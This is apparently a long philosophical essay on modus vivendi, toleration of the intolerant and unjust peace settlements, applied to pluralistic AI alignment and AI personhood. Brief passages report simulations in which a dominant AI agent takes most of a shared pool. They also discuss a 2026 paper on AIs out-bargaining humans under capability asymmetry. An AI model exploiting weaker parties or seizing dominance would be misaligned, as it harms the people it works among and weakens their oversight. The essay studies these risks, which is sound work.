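Advanced AI might produce an advantage of that kind. A company could build systems that its competitors cannot match, or a government could take control of such a company. AI could also change the balance of power between rulers and their subjects. Rulers have often kept the peace with their subjects because they needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers. A ruler whose machines did most of that work would lose less by quarrelling with them, which in the game means that the ruler's $P$ would be higher.

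Leibo and colleagues reply that institutions must prevent any one group from becoming dominant enough to threaten the whole. They expect groups that depend on one another to find practical reasons to compromise. This view belongs to what Rawls called the Hobbesian strand in liberalism, which holds that a well-designed constitution can balance powers so that self-interest serves public ends. Rawls thought that even skilful design leaves a peace resting on a "fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". The Peace of Westphalia suggests that he underrated design, but that settlement worked because several armed parties could each punish a breach.

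It is unclear who could do the same to a dominant AI developer. Under polycentric governance, app developers and platforms would share authority with the company that supplies the base model, but many of them depend on that company, which could cut them off. A regulator has power of its own, but a single national regulator would be like the French Crown, which kept the peace under one king and destroyed it under another, and there is no regulator with authority over relations between states.

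Leibo and colleagues describe two problems with joint efforts to prevent human extinction. Such an effort may never begin if everyone fears that the others won't join, and once it has begun, each participant gains by leaving the burden to the rest. Both problems apply equally to joint enforcement against a leader. Every weaker state would like somebody to restrain the leader, but some may do better by becoming its ally. Leibo and colleagues call for monitoring and sanctions, but they do not say who would sanction a party that already outmatched everyone else. The sanctions would have to work earlier, while the leader still needed the others.

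Frequent changes in the top-ranked AI model suggest that the competition is close. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year, but that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Some of the 17 changes may have been between models from the same company. The website Globaia, whose index values differ somewhat from Epoch's, counts 12 changes between laboratories since March 2023.

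The leading AI models are not far ahead of their competitors. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It also finds that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, though the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

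These figures show that no company has yet made a lead in measured capability last. That is mildly encouraging for a peace based on interests. A company that expects to be second in two months has a reason to support rules that protect whoever is second, much like a party that may lose the next election. But the leader could also be tempted to make its short lead permanent if it saw a way to do so in time.

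The figures do not show that power is widely dispersed. The index measures how models perform on tests, but a company's power also depends on its chips, money, customers and influence over governments. A few companies could take turns leading while all of them moved further ahead of everyone else. Outsiders can score only the models they can access, so a company may have a stronger one that it keeps private. And since every change of leader so far has been within one country, the turnover is not evidence about the balance of power between states.

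A four-month gap matters more for some uses than for others. A school choosing a classroom assistant would hardly notice it, while a government facing a cyberattack might. Open models give communities some independence from any one provider, because they can keep using a downloaded model after a company changes its terms. They still need computers to run it, and they will fall behind unless somebody keeps releasing new models.

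## How do these theories treat the intolerant and those outside the terms?

Even a lasting settlement leaves some people outside it. Some reject its terms and may be able to wreck it, like a party that would abolish elections if it won one. Others, including children, people not yet born and, if they count, animals, never had a say in the terms and mostly have to live with them.

### When may the tolerant restrict the intolerant?

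The philosopher Karl Popper described the paradox of tolerance in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). If a society tolerates everyone without limit, people who want to destroy tolerance may succeed. Popper concluded that a tolerant society must claim a right to suppress intolerant movements, by force if necessary. But he thought suppression most unwise while argument and public opinion could keep a movement in check, a condition that people who quote him often leave out. He had in mind leaders who forbid their followers to listen to argument and teach them to answer it with fists or pistols. He also wanted the law to treat incitement to intolerance as a crime. That rule is stricter than his condition for suppression, because a speaker could break it even while public opinion kept the movement in check.

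In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls separates two questions that Popper treats as one. One is whether an intolerant sect may complain if others restrict it. Rawls says it may not, because people can complain only about violations of principles they accept. A member of the sect might answer that he makes no exception for himself, since he thinks everyone must obey God. Rawls replies that people who did not know their own religion would never agree to let one interpretation of God's will bind everyone.

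Rawls allows the tolerant to restrict an intolerant sect only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and free institutions are in danger. The sect's lack of grounds for complaint is not enough to justify restriction, because other citizens can object on behalf of justice. He expected most sects to grow attached to liberty after living under a just constitution for long enough. If a sect is too strong at the start, or grows too fast for this to happen, he admits that philosophy alone cannot settle what to do.

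In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls compares containing doctrines that reject democratic freedoms to containing war and disease. His rule for political speech is still very permissive. A government may suppress calls for revolution only in a constitutional crisis so severe that free institutions can no longer work, and he thought the United States had never faced one. People with unreasonable doctrines keep their basic rights, but the terms of cooperation do not have to be acceptable to them. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) says that people who put religious truth above fair terms with others hold a politically unreasonable doctrine, and that "within political liberalism nothing more need be said".

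Quong gives the unreasonable fewer rights. They would keep the ordinary protections of citizenship, such as a fair trial, but would have no right to use their liberties against the equal standing of others. In an interview with 3:16 AM, *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he denies that neo-Nazis have a protected right to march claiming that other citizens lack equal standing. He compares this supposed right to a right to steal. The state could still decide not to ban a march, for instance because a ban would win the marchers sympathy.

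In 1977 a small American Nazi party planned to march in Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived. The party was no danger to free institutions, so Rawls's rule protects the march, as the courts did, but Quong's rule does not. Quong's comparison with theft is imperfect, because theft does its harm at once, whereas much of the harm in a march depends on whom it persuades. But a march past survivors' homes also frightens people directly, and Rawls's test gives that fear little weight.

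Pennanen (2015), in *Political liberalism and the preventive containment of unreasonable beliefs and behavior*, raises significant worries about Quong's case for preventive containment. Prevention requires officials to guess which views will spread, and they may find the government's opponents especially alarming.

German courts have tried both approaches. In 1956 the Federal Constitutional Court banned the Communist Party, which had won 2.2 per cent of the vote in 1953, because of its aims, without requiring any prospect of success. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right NPD, finding that the party's aims were unconstitutional but that it had no realistic chance of achieving them. In 2024 the court excluded the same party from state funding for six years but left it free to campaign. This seems a sensible penalty for a movement that is hostile to democracy but too weak to endanger it.

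### Different lines, different losses

| Theorist | Who is outside the terms | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | Movements that answer argument with force | Freedom to organise, once argument and public opinion fail |
| Rawls | People who reject equal basic liberties | A claim that the terms be acceptable to them, and some liberty if free institutions are in danger |
| Quong | People who deny that citizens are free and equal | Any right to act on that denial |
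| Gray | Regimes that can survive only by inflicting universal evils | Legitimacy |
| Mouffe | People who reject liberty and equality for all | Standing as adversaries |
| Rorty | People whose aims cannot fit with those of other citizens | A reply in terms they accept |
| Hampshire | People who refuse to hear the other side | The power to decide alone |

Gray's line separates legitimate regimes from illegitimate ones, so it offers little guidance on a violent sect inside a legitimate state. He would leave the sect to that state, provided the state did not itself inflict universal evils. Judging a regime illegitimate also does not settle whether anyone should overthrow it, since the resulting civil war might be worse.

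In *On the Political*, Mouffe says that a democracy excludes some demands because they attack its basic institutions, and that it need not call them evil. She also criticised the moral outrage in other European countries when Austria's far-right Freedom Party joined the government in 2000. She thought the outrage replaced any analysis of why people had voted for the party. So under her criterion, a party that liberals find repellent may still be included if it accepts elections and equal citizenship, though opponents will often doubt that its acceptance is sincere.

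In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that subordinating every aim to a single end strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad, and his examples include Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits. Rorty borrows the word "mad" in *The Priority of Democracy to Philosophy*, applying it to Loyola and Nietzsche as enemies of liberal democracy because "we" cannot see them as fellow citizens whose plans might fit in with other people's. He adds that upbringing and history determine what "we" can take seriously. He refuses to argue in their terms, but that does not mean taking away their rights. The example should still make liberals cautious, because Jesuits now run universities in many democracies, which suggests that a tradition that looks impossible to fit in at one time may fit in well later.

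Hampshire's principle also protects people who would not extend it to others. The Nazi leaders had denied their victims any hearing, yet at Nuremberg they had lawyers and could answer the charges. One of them was Ernst Kaltenbrunner, whom Hampshire had interrogated while serving as a British intelligence officer. A fair procedure can give such people a hearing while denying them the power to judge anyone else. But, as Hampshire conceded, it cannot make groups that prefer force take part.

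### The dilemma of minimum terms

All these theorists face the same dilemma. Suppose the minimum terms forbid trials for heresy, and one group believes that God commands such trials. That group will reject the terms on principle. If every group has to accept the terms on principle, the terms can forbid only acts that no group believes it must perform. Such terms exclude nobody, but they leave heretics unprotected. Terms that forbid the trials protect heretics, but the group can say that others imposed the terms on it.

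Gray's solution is a bargain in which the group can accept the ban for the sake of peace, even if it thinks the ban is wrong. This works if the group wants peace enough, but the heretics' safety then depends on how the group judges its chances in a fight. The heretics may also be too few to take part in the bargaining.

Rawls and Quong require the terms to be acceptable only to reasonable people, so the heresy-hunters' agreement isn't required. Billingham argues that Quong's perfectionist opponents, liberals who think the state should promote good ways of life, can define the relevant group of citizens in their own way. They can then claim, as Quong does, that their view is justified to all reasonable citizens. A theocrat could go further and count only believers as reasonable. Quong's best reply is that he is working out what follows from freedom and equality for people who already accept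 them. That is a legitimate project, but it gives the heresy-hunters no reason to agree.

Van Schoelandt (2014), in *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason*, distinguishes interpersonal justification, which offers a particular person reasons he can accept, from impersonal justification, which shows only that there are good reasons for an act. Theories of public reason commonly require coercion to rest on reasons accessible to all citizens, so they seem unable to justify stopping a deeply illiberal person from violating someone's rights. An impersonal justification may still be available. Most people think the police can stop a murderer without giving a reason he would accept. But a liberal who relies on impersonal justification has to give up the claim that the state justifies its force to everyone it coerces.

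Another approach restricts what people may do without taking away their membership. A group that believes in heresy trials may go on believing in them, preaching in favour of them and voting, but it may not hold one. Scanlon, in *The Difficulty of Tolerance*, points out that some lasting disagreements, unlike racial prejudice, are compatible with full respect for one's opponents. People who want heresy trials do not show heretics that respect. The state can still show it to the people who want the trials while stopping them from holding any, which takes away a power over others that nobody else has over them.

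This does not remove the dilemma, since a believer who thinks God demands the trials will not see the loss as small. But it seems the best answer available, because it protects the heretic while taking as little as possible from the believer. It also leaves the believer free to argue that the line is in the wrong place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that early defenders of toleration appealed to human fallibility, which also applies to the people who set the limits of toleration.

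### People and animals without a say

People who never had a say in the terms often have nothing to bargain with. Hume imagined humans living among rational creatures too weak to make their resentment felt. He thought compassion would require humans to treat these creatures gently, but the rules of justice would not apply to them.

The treaty game gives a similar result. If the victim can never fight back, the attacker gets $T$ every year, not just once. That is more than $R$, the yearly value of peace, so attacking is better however patient the attacker is. The people of 2150 are in the victim's position if people today leave them a damaged climate. A peace based only on interest does not protect them, so any protection must come from the principles or sympathy of people alive now.

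Rawls protects future people through a thought experiment in which the bargainers do not know which generation they belong to. They must choose a rate of saving that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. This gives people not yet born a claim of justice, although they cannot threaten or reward anyone.

Foreigners are harder for Rawls to include, because he treats a society as closed, with members who enter by birth and leave by death. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he has representatives of whole peoples choose the terms on which their peoples deal with each other. Liberal peoples are to tolerate "decent" ones, which are not liberal but respect basic human rights and consult their members, a position surprisingly close to Gray's. A woman barred from high office because of her religion would have a complaint of justice in a liberal society, but if she lived in a decent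 one, Rawls would not let foreign governments press that complaint for her.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls counts children as full members because he asks for the capacity to develop a sense of justice, not a developed one. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note, he put off any full discussion of people who will never have that capacity, and Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum, among others, have found this inadequate. Gray's minimum does better on this point because torture and hunger are evils for a severely disabled person whether or not she could ever take part in a negotiation.

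Rawls thought people owe animals compassion but not justice. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka have proposed giving animals different kinds of political standing within a liberal democracy. Paez and Magaña, whose 2026 paper Howells-Whitaker and Lazar discuss, want public justification to weigh the claims of every being that can feel. They concede that no consensus supports this, and that securing one would mean treating people who reject it as unreasonable. The dilemma of minimum terms therefore applies here too, since the terms can protect pigs only by overriding some of the people who eat them.

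Trustees can speak for those who cannot speak for themselves. The Whanganui River has two, one chosen by the Crown and one by the Māori groups connected with the river, and Wales has a commissioner for future generations. This is better than having no representative, but neither the river nor future generations can dismiss a trustee who serves them badly.

### Could an AI system be a citizen?

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think an AI system without feelings could in principle meet Rawls's definition of a citizen, and they argue that such a system would have a claim to be included. Suppose it keeps to fair terms, pursues its own aims and helps produce a country's wealth, but the humans tell it that it will get no share, whatever it argues, because it has no experiences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that these are not terms of cooperation, since one side contributes and the other takes everything.

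They also reject sentience, the capacity to feel, as the test. If an upgrade gave such a system the faint sentience of a shrimp and changed nothing else, the system would suddenly go from the moral standing of a chair to that of a citizen. Requiring more sentience would mean setting a threshold that nobody knows how to measure. Giving persons more rights the more sentient they are would produce a caste system.

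They describe four possible responses:

- add a sentience requirement to Rawls's definition of a person
- replace the definition with one that openly rests on a contested view of the mind
- admit AI persons on the same terms as human beings
- admit them and work out new terms for both

They tentatively prefer the last. AI persons could copy themselves at will, for example, so nobody would know how to apply the rule of one person, one vote.

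The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks Rawls's definition implicitly excludes machines, but it is less convincing about unfairness. The example of the shared wealth gets much of its force from the history of human workers who were cheated and suffered as a result. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that a person's dignity lies in reasoning and choosing, but many reasonable people would disagree. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also expect that AI persons, if they ever exist, will be deliberately designed. A company could then create as many new citizens as it could afford and shape their idea of the good beforehand. Any new terms would have to address this problem before addressing voting.

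Many politicians would rather rule out legal personhood for AI systems. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that since 2022 a dozen American states have considered bills that would deny it in advance.

In their paper on AI personhood, Leibo and colleagues instead treat every kind of personhood, moral as well as legal, as a status that a community confers by collective decision. This is useful for practical questions, because a court can make an AI system answerable for a contract without settling whether it is conscious. But as an account of moral standing, it has the uncomfortable implication that if a society decided enslaved people were not persons, then in that society they were not. Leibo and colleagues could condemn the decision by the norms of their own community, as Rorty would, but most people would say that the enslaved were persons all along and that the society was terribly wrong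 about them.

### Who draws the line for an AI system?

In their 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues say that managing conflict "doesn't imply 'anything goes'". In their framework, the base provider's guardrails and the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes serve as limits on toleration.

People agree so widely in condemning war crimes partly because the condemnation is abstract. Hardly any government defends war crimes, but many deny having committed them. An assistant that has to say whether a particular bombing was a war crime cannot rely on the general agreement, and somebody will reject whatever it says.

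Leibo and colleagues warn that designers build in their own thick morality, and this warning applies to the guardrails too. If they are right, communities can shape their own systems only within limits that reflect the morality of one company's staff. The authors do not explain why that company should have this authority over communities that had no part in choosing it.

Other proposals for pluralist AI have the same gap. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* describes "Overton pluralism", in which a model covers the spectrum of reasonable responses to a question. Somebody has to decide which responses are reasonable, and Rawls's critics have shown how much can depend on how "reasonable" is defined. *Position* openly proposes a non-negotiable minimum, under which AI systems would be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for pluralism beyond that. The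 paper addresses the objection that this minimum is itself culturally laden. The objection is strongest against lawfulness. In a country where leaving the state religion is a crime, a law-abiding assistant might have to refuse to advise someone who wanted to leave. Where the law requires a false account of a massacre, the assistant could not be both lawful and honest.

The theories would also set different limits on an assistant. Suppose a member of a movement for religious rule asks it to explain the movement's doctrine, write a leaflet for a local election, and find the home addresses of people who have left the faith. None of the theorists would want the assistant to supply the addresses. Berlin would especially want it to explain the doctrine, because he thought people should understand outlooks they do not share. The theorists would disagree about the leaflet. If the leaflet called for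 unequal citizenship, Quong would say the member had no right to spread it. Rawls would protect it from censorship as long as the movement was no danger to free institutions.

A company that declines to write the leaflet has not censored it, since the member can write it himself or use another model. But if all the leading companies declined, a small movement might find it much harder to compete with parties that had an assistant's help. A legislature has a better claim than a company to set limits on what a model will write, because voters can replace it, though foreigners and children who use the model cannot vote. Whoever sets the limits could at least publish them with reasons and let people appeal to someone outside the company.

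Leibo and colleagues posted a version on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where one reader thought the whole approach too accommodating. The reader said that part of them sees some practices as "just moral atrocities full stop" and would push back against communities that consider those practices essential to their culture, "instead of compromising with them".

Leibo and colleagues can accept some of this, since their view allows people to condemn extreme acts and defend that condemnation politically. They could add that people feel just as strongly about breaches of merely local rules, so feeling certain that a practice is an atrocity does not show that it is one. This warning is fair, but it applies equally to their own example of war crimes, whose condemnation they do not propose to reconsider. The reader is right that a theory of coexistence has to say when compromise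 should stop.

The reader prefers "future-proof ethics", an idea from the writer Holden Karnofsky. It derives moral judgements from a few consistent principles, chiefly a modest form of utilitarianism and concern for every being that can feel. Under these principles, many atrocities would clearly be wrong, and the interests of animals would count even though animals have no say in setting guardrails. But many religious believers and many farmers would reject these principles. A company that built them into its guardrails would still have to decide what to say to those people when they asked for help.

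## Does putting coexistence first protect existing power and injustice?

People can also take part in the bargaining, accept the result and still get very little, because they would have had even less without a deal. Bargained terms reflect what each side could get without a deal, so if past injustice determined what each could get, the peace preserves that injustice. This is a common objection to modus vivendi, and it applies equally to the conflict-management view.

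### How a fair rule gives an unequal result

The Nash rule that Mushkani and colleagues considered maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal, so a party gets more if it would do better without a deal. Suppose two parties are dividing 10 units. If both would get 0 without a deal, the rule maximises $x(10-x)$, where $x$ is the first party's share, and each party gets 5. If the first party would get 4 without a deal and the second would still get 0, the rule maximises $(x-4)(10-x)$, and the first party gets 7 and the second 3.

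Under the rule, each party gains 3 units over its fallback, so all the inequality comes from the fallbacks. The result is the same whether the first party earned its 4 units or its grandparents took them from the second party's grandparents.

A threat can increase a party's share as much as property does. Suppose the first party has a fallback of 0 but can make the second lose 4 units if the talks fail. The rule then maximises $x(14-x)$, which again gives the first party 7 and the second 3.

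Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach. They suggest the Nash rule as one way to define the ideal agreement, with gains measured from "a non-cooperative baseline". They also require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. This rules out threats made during negotiations, but it does not settle what to do about land that somebody's grandparents stole. To correct the baseline for past wrongs, an AI system would need to know which ones to undo, and people who disagree about justice will disagree about that.

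One of their shortcuts may do better here than the ideal of a full bargain. When such a bargain would take too much effort to work out, they suggest that an AI system might by default give everyone's welfare equal weight. If the parties have the same needs, and each extra unit matters less to whoever already has more, equal weights give them 5 each, whatever their fallbacks are.

Humans could one day be the weaker party. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes a case in which AIs compete for a partnership with humans. An AI that could secure a fraction $\theta$ of the partnership's value without the humans will offer them a share of up to $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.4, the humans can get 0.6, but if it is 0.9, they can get only 0.1. Competition has already given them everything the partnership adds to what the AI could secure without them, so more competition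 wouldn't raise their share.

### Peace at other people's expense

In these examples, both parties take part in the bargaining. In 1877, however, American politicians settled a dispute largely at the expense of people who had no part in the negotiations. Republicans and Democrats both claimed to have won the 1876 presidential election, and some Democrats threatened to obstruct the count in Congress. A commission awarded all the disputed votes to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes. The Democrats let the count finish after informal talks in which Hayes's allies indicated that he would stop using federal troops to protect the last Republican governments in the South. That April, Hayes ordered the soldiers guarding the statehouses of South Carolina and Louisiana back to barracks, and both governments fell.

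Historians dispute how much this bargain, known as the Compromise of 1877, changed. Northern support for protecting the rights of former slaves was already fading, and most of the soldiers had already left. The new governors promised to respect Black citizens' rights, but nobody made them keep the promise. Louisiana still had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896. The state wrote a new constitution in 1898 to exclude them, and by 1904 only about 1,300 were registered. The Compromise was only one cause of this, but it helped remove the force that might have prevented it.

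The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended a war in Bosnia that had killed about 100,000 people, but it also created a constitution that gives some citizens more political rights than others. The constitution recognises three "constituent peoples", Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, and gives each a seat in a three-member presidency. Voters in one half of the country, the Federation, elect the Bosniak and the Croat, and voters in the other half, Republika Srpska, elect the Serb. People from other groups cannot stand, and neither can a Bosniak who lives in Republika Srpska. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this at the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2009 that the constitution discriminated against them.

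The Court accepted that the rules had once served a purpose. The Council of Europe's *Notes on the Agenda* (2025) quotes the Court's view that a very fragile ceasefire was in effect when the rules were written, and that peace required the approval of the three peoples. But in a 2014 judgment the Court said that, more than eighteen years after the war, there could no longer be any reason to keep them.

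Bosnia has kept them anyway. In November 2022 a dozen parties promised to change the constitution within six months of forming governments at all levels, but according to the Council of Europe that deadline passed in August 2024 without concrete progress. In July 2026 ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, still listed ethnic and residency limits on who may vote and stand for office among the problems Bosnia had not addressed. OKO.press' *Bośnia* reported that the country voted under these limits again on 4 October, in its fifth general election since the judgment. According to East Journal's *BOSNIA*, a report published later that month by the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission, with data up to March 2026, found that a working group set up in October 2025 to draft constitutional amendments had met only twice.

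Bosnia has carried out 83 per cent of the Court's judgments concerning it, about 170 decisions, but not the five key ones on elections, according to an account of a meeting published by the Parliamentary Assembly of Bosnia and Herzegovina. Those five require changes to the constitution, which need the consent of parties that do well under the present rules. *Šesnaest godina političkog ping-ponga*, an article in the Sarajevo newspaper Dnevni avaz, says that politicians in rival camps benefit from the lack of a solution, and that parties in Republika Srpska show little interest because their seat is already secure. These claims about motives are guesses, but they fit the record.

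### Negative peace and rotten compromises

In April 1963 Martin Luther King Jr. was in jail for leading protests against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. Eight white clergymen had called the protests unwise and untimely. In an open letter replying to them, King complained of white moderates who preferred "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to a positive peace, in which there is justice.

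King wrote that the protests were meant to force Birmingham to negotiate after it had refused. In the example above, suppose the first party is the city's white shopkeepers, and a boycott cuts their fallback from 4 to 1. The rule then maximises $(x-1)(10-x)$, and the shares become 5.5 and 4.5. In May, the merchants agreed to desegregate their lunch counters and hire Black staff for better jobs. Someone who judged the city only by how calm it was would have advised against the boycott, even though it helped to produce fairer terms.

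King's contrast leaves open when an unjust peace is still worth accepting. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit addresses this in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). He thinks peace often justifies giving up some justice, but that nobody should make a rotten compromise, even for peace. He defines a rotten compromise as an agreement that establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation. One of his examples is the agreement at Yalta in 1945 to send Soviet citizens back to Stalin, many of them against their will. Gray's minimum is a test of a regime's legitimacy, whereas Margalit's test also applies to outsiders who make a deal with the regime.

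Dayton seems to pass this test. It bars Finci from the presidency, which humiliates him but is not systematic cruelty, and it ended a war that was systematically cruel. The Compromise of 1877 is harder to judge. Nobody in the talks agreed to a regime of racial terror, and Hayes's order only moved some soldiers. But armed groups had been killing Black voters for years, so the negotiators could foresee much of what would follow. Foreseeable results should count, so the compromise was rotten or close to it. Margalit's test identifies agreements that people should refuse, but it gives little help with a peace like Dayton, which was worth accepting and is still unjust.

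### Minorities within minorities

A bargain between groups can also be unjust to some of their members. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised this problem in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* In the 1980s the French government quietly allowed immigrant men to bring more than one wife into the country. The wives eventually told journalists that they had barely tolerated polygamy in their countries of origin and found it unbearable in France. Okin remarks that the government could have learned this years earlier. Her critics reply that she treats minority cultures as more uniform than they are. Their complaint is reasonable, and it strengthens the case for asking more than one member what the group wants.

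The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar discusses the case of Julia Martinez in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001). Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American people in New Mexico. The Pueblo's rules excluded her children from membership because she had married an outsider, although they accepted the children of men who married outsiders. In 1978 the United States Supreme Court left the matter to the Pueblo. Respecting a community that outsiders had long oppressed therefore harmed some of its women. Shachar rejects the answer that such women can leave, because it leaves the injured person to solve the problem.

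She proposes dividing authority over a single subject. A religious community might decide whether two people are married under religious law, while the state decides how they divide their property if they separate. Neither can settle everything alone, and members can turn from one authority to the other at agreed points if the first fails them. This gives both a reason to treat members well. Women in the Ottoman millets had a rough version of this protection when they could choose between courts.

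Letting communities customize AI raises Okin's question of who speaks for the community. Suppose a religious council sets up an AI assistant for its families and tells it to answer questions about marriage only from religious law. A woman asks what will happen to her home and children if she leaves her husband. The assistant explains the religious rules and refers her to the elders, one of whom is her husband's uncle, and the council would consider this an appropriate answer.

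Under a scheme like Shachar's, the council could decide how the assistant explains religious law, but the woman could always ask about state law as well, and the council could not read her questions. Polycentric governance could allow this, because Leibo and colleagues include individual users among their centres of authority. But they do not say who prevails when a user and her community disagree. If the community prevails, customization may give its leaders more control over her than before, since they could not previously decide what she found when she looked something up.

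### What peace offers the weak

Defenders of coexistence can reply that war usually hurts the weak most. Bosnia's Roma and Jews were in more danger during the war than they have been under the constitution. That was a good reason for the negotiators at Dayton not to hold out for equal rights while people were being killed, but it is a poor reason to keep the rules thirty years later, unless amending them would restart the war. The argument also rewards leaders who can threaten to restart a war, because they can call any demand for equality a threat to peace. And peace can leave the weak exposed to violence. The Equal Justice Initiative, an American legal charity, has documented more than 4,000 lynchings of Black people between 1877 and 1950.

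A peace settlement can also be a starting point for reform. The theories of Horton and Wendt allow for this, since people who accept a compromise may still think it unjust and keep working for better terms. The settlement of 1877 left the constitutional amendments on equal protection and voting rights in place, and lawyers used the equal protection guarantee to win *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. But most Black citizens in the Deep South could not vote until after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Reform is slow or impossible when the terms of a settlement take away the means of seeking it, as happened to Black voters after 1877, or give a veto to the people who benefit from those terms, as in Bosnia.

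Mouffe and other agonists would keep the terms of coexistence open to challenge. They share King's view that tension can be useful, and their reply addresses the problem of unjust power most directly. But people who want to make the terms worse can challenge them too. White Southern Democrats challenged and, partly through violence, defeated the governments that protected Black voters. Mouffe could say that these Democrats were enemies rather than adversaries because they rejected equality. But somebody has to enforce that distinction, and in 1877 Hayes withdrew the soldiers who might have done so.

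### Learning from people who can punish

Some police forces use software that learns from past arrests to predict where crime will occur. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, Travis LaCroix points out that arrest records measure police activity better than they measure crime. A heavily policed neighbourhood produces more arrests, so the software sends more police there, who make more arrests. The residents are the most affected but the least able to get the model corrected. Arrest is an official form of disapproval, so the software in effect learns from the people who have the power to punish.

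The appropriateness framework risks a similar bias. It makes sanctions (expressions of approval and disapproval) the "universal interface" through which AI systems learn norms. In their 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues call an actor sensitive to a sanction if remembering others' disapproval of a behaviour makes the actor less likely to repeat it. Their definition covers only what people express, and people who fear retaliation often keep quiet.

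Suppose a manager and nine employees share an assistant that changes shifts at short notice. The manager approves of every change. The nine employees disapprove, but they fear for their jobs, so each complains about only one change in fifty. After 100 changes, the assistant has received 100 approvals and 18 complaints. If it counts each equally, it will treat the practice as appropriate, although nine of the ten people in the office think it is wrong.

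Leibo and colleagues think one of the main functions of sanctions is to show third parties what a community expects, including who may criticise whom. A new employee who sees the assistant treat late changes as normal may conclude that complaining is out of place, and the assistant would then be strengthening the norm that misled it.

In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues illustrate harmful norms with research by Linda Babcock and others, which found that women are asked to do necessary but unrewarding work more often than men, and agree to it more often. An assistant that assigned such work by office custom would ask women first and hear few complaints. The paper also mentions norms against discussing politics, which can conceal how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. A system with enough context might learn to discount praise from a boss and silence from frightened employees. But its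 designers would have to decide that silence under threat is not consent, a judgment they could not derive from any record of sanctions.

*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) warns that models trained to imitate real bargaining outcomes will reproduce the imbalances of power in them. If an AI mediator learned from wage talks in which women had settled for less than men, it could recommend a lower wage for the next woman and call it typical.

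### Who runs the procedure?

Fair procedures are the usual answer to such problems, but somebody has to run them. In *some notes on value alignment*, Bashir admires Iason Gabriel's search for fair procedures but says Gabriel "largely brackets who controls the procedures". Bashir thinks Gabriel's approach would work if the people in control were fairly benign. He adds that when people have no common ground, control matters even more because no procedure is neutral.

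Experiments with AI agents suggest that much can depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents drew on a common pool and received nearly equal payoffs when they had equal power. In the harshest version with a dominant agent, equality fell by about 20 per cent on average across six models. The dominant agent took 95.5 per cent of the remaining pool in runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but only 20.5 per cent in runs with its o3 model. The weaker agents' share therefore depended on how much the dominant one chose to take. These are simulations with models that are no longer current, and they do not show how a company would behave.

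The company that provides an assistant decides which council may speak for a community, whose feedback enters training and how users can appeal. It could consult many communities and still keep every important decision for itself. Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that current methods mostly reflect the preferences of a narrow group and concentrate control in institutions that are already influential. They propose attention to context, pluralism and participation, which resemble the design principles of the appropriateness framework, but they admit that these remedies cannot replace wider social change.

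### What could Leibo and colleagues add?

Leibo and colleagues count coercion, such as enforced desegregation, and the self-interest of powerful stakeholders among the sources of stability. Both can also serve injustice. In 1957 federal soldiers protected nine Black pupils entering a white high school in Little Rock, Arkansas. Eighty years earlier, the withdrawal of federal soldiers had helped white Southerners take away Black citizens' rights. Either decision could lead to a stable order, so stability alone can't explain why protecting the pupils was right.

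The framework could deal with part of this problem without assuming shared values. Leibo and colleagues want to prevent sudden, destructive conflict, and hidden grievances are one source of it. The communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 partly because people hid what they thought. Leibo and colleagues therefore have a reason to give people safe, anonymous ways to object, and to require developers to look for users who have stopped complaining. Terms that favour one group could also expire unless the parties renew them. Under such a rule, Bosnia's ethnic limits on candidates might have lapsed after ten years, while the ceasefire and the rest of the constitution continued. Parties with very different values could accept this rule because none knows who will be weaker in ten years.

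These measures do the least for people who will never be able to cause trouble. Bosnia's Roma and Jews are too few to threaten the peace, and the woman asking about divorce may never complain. To protect them, Leibo and colleagues would need to add the premise that everyone who has to live under the terms counts, including those who can't disrupt them. Many moral traditions could support this premise for their own reasons, but some communities would reject it, so the dilemma of minimum terms would return.
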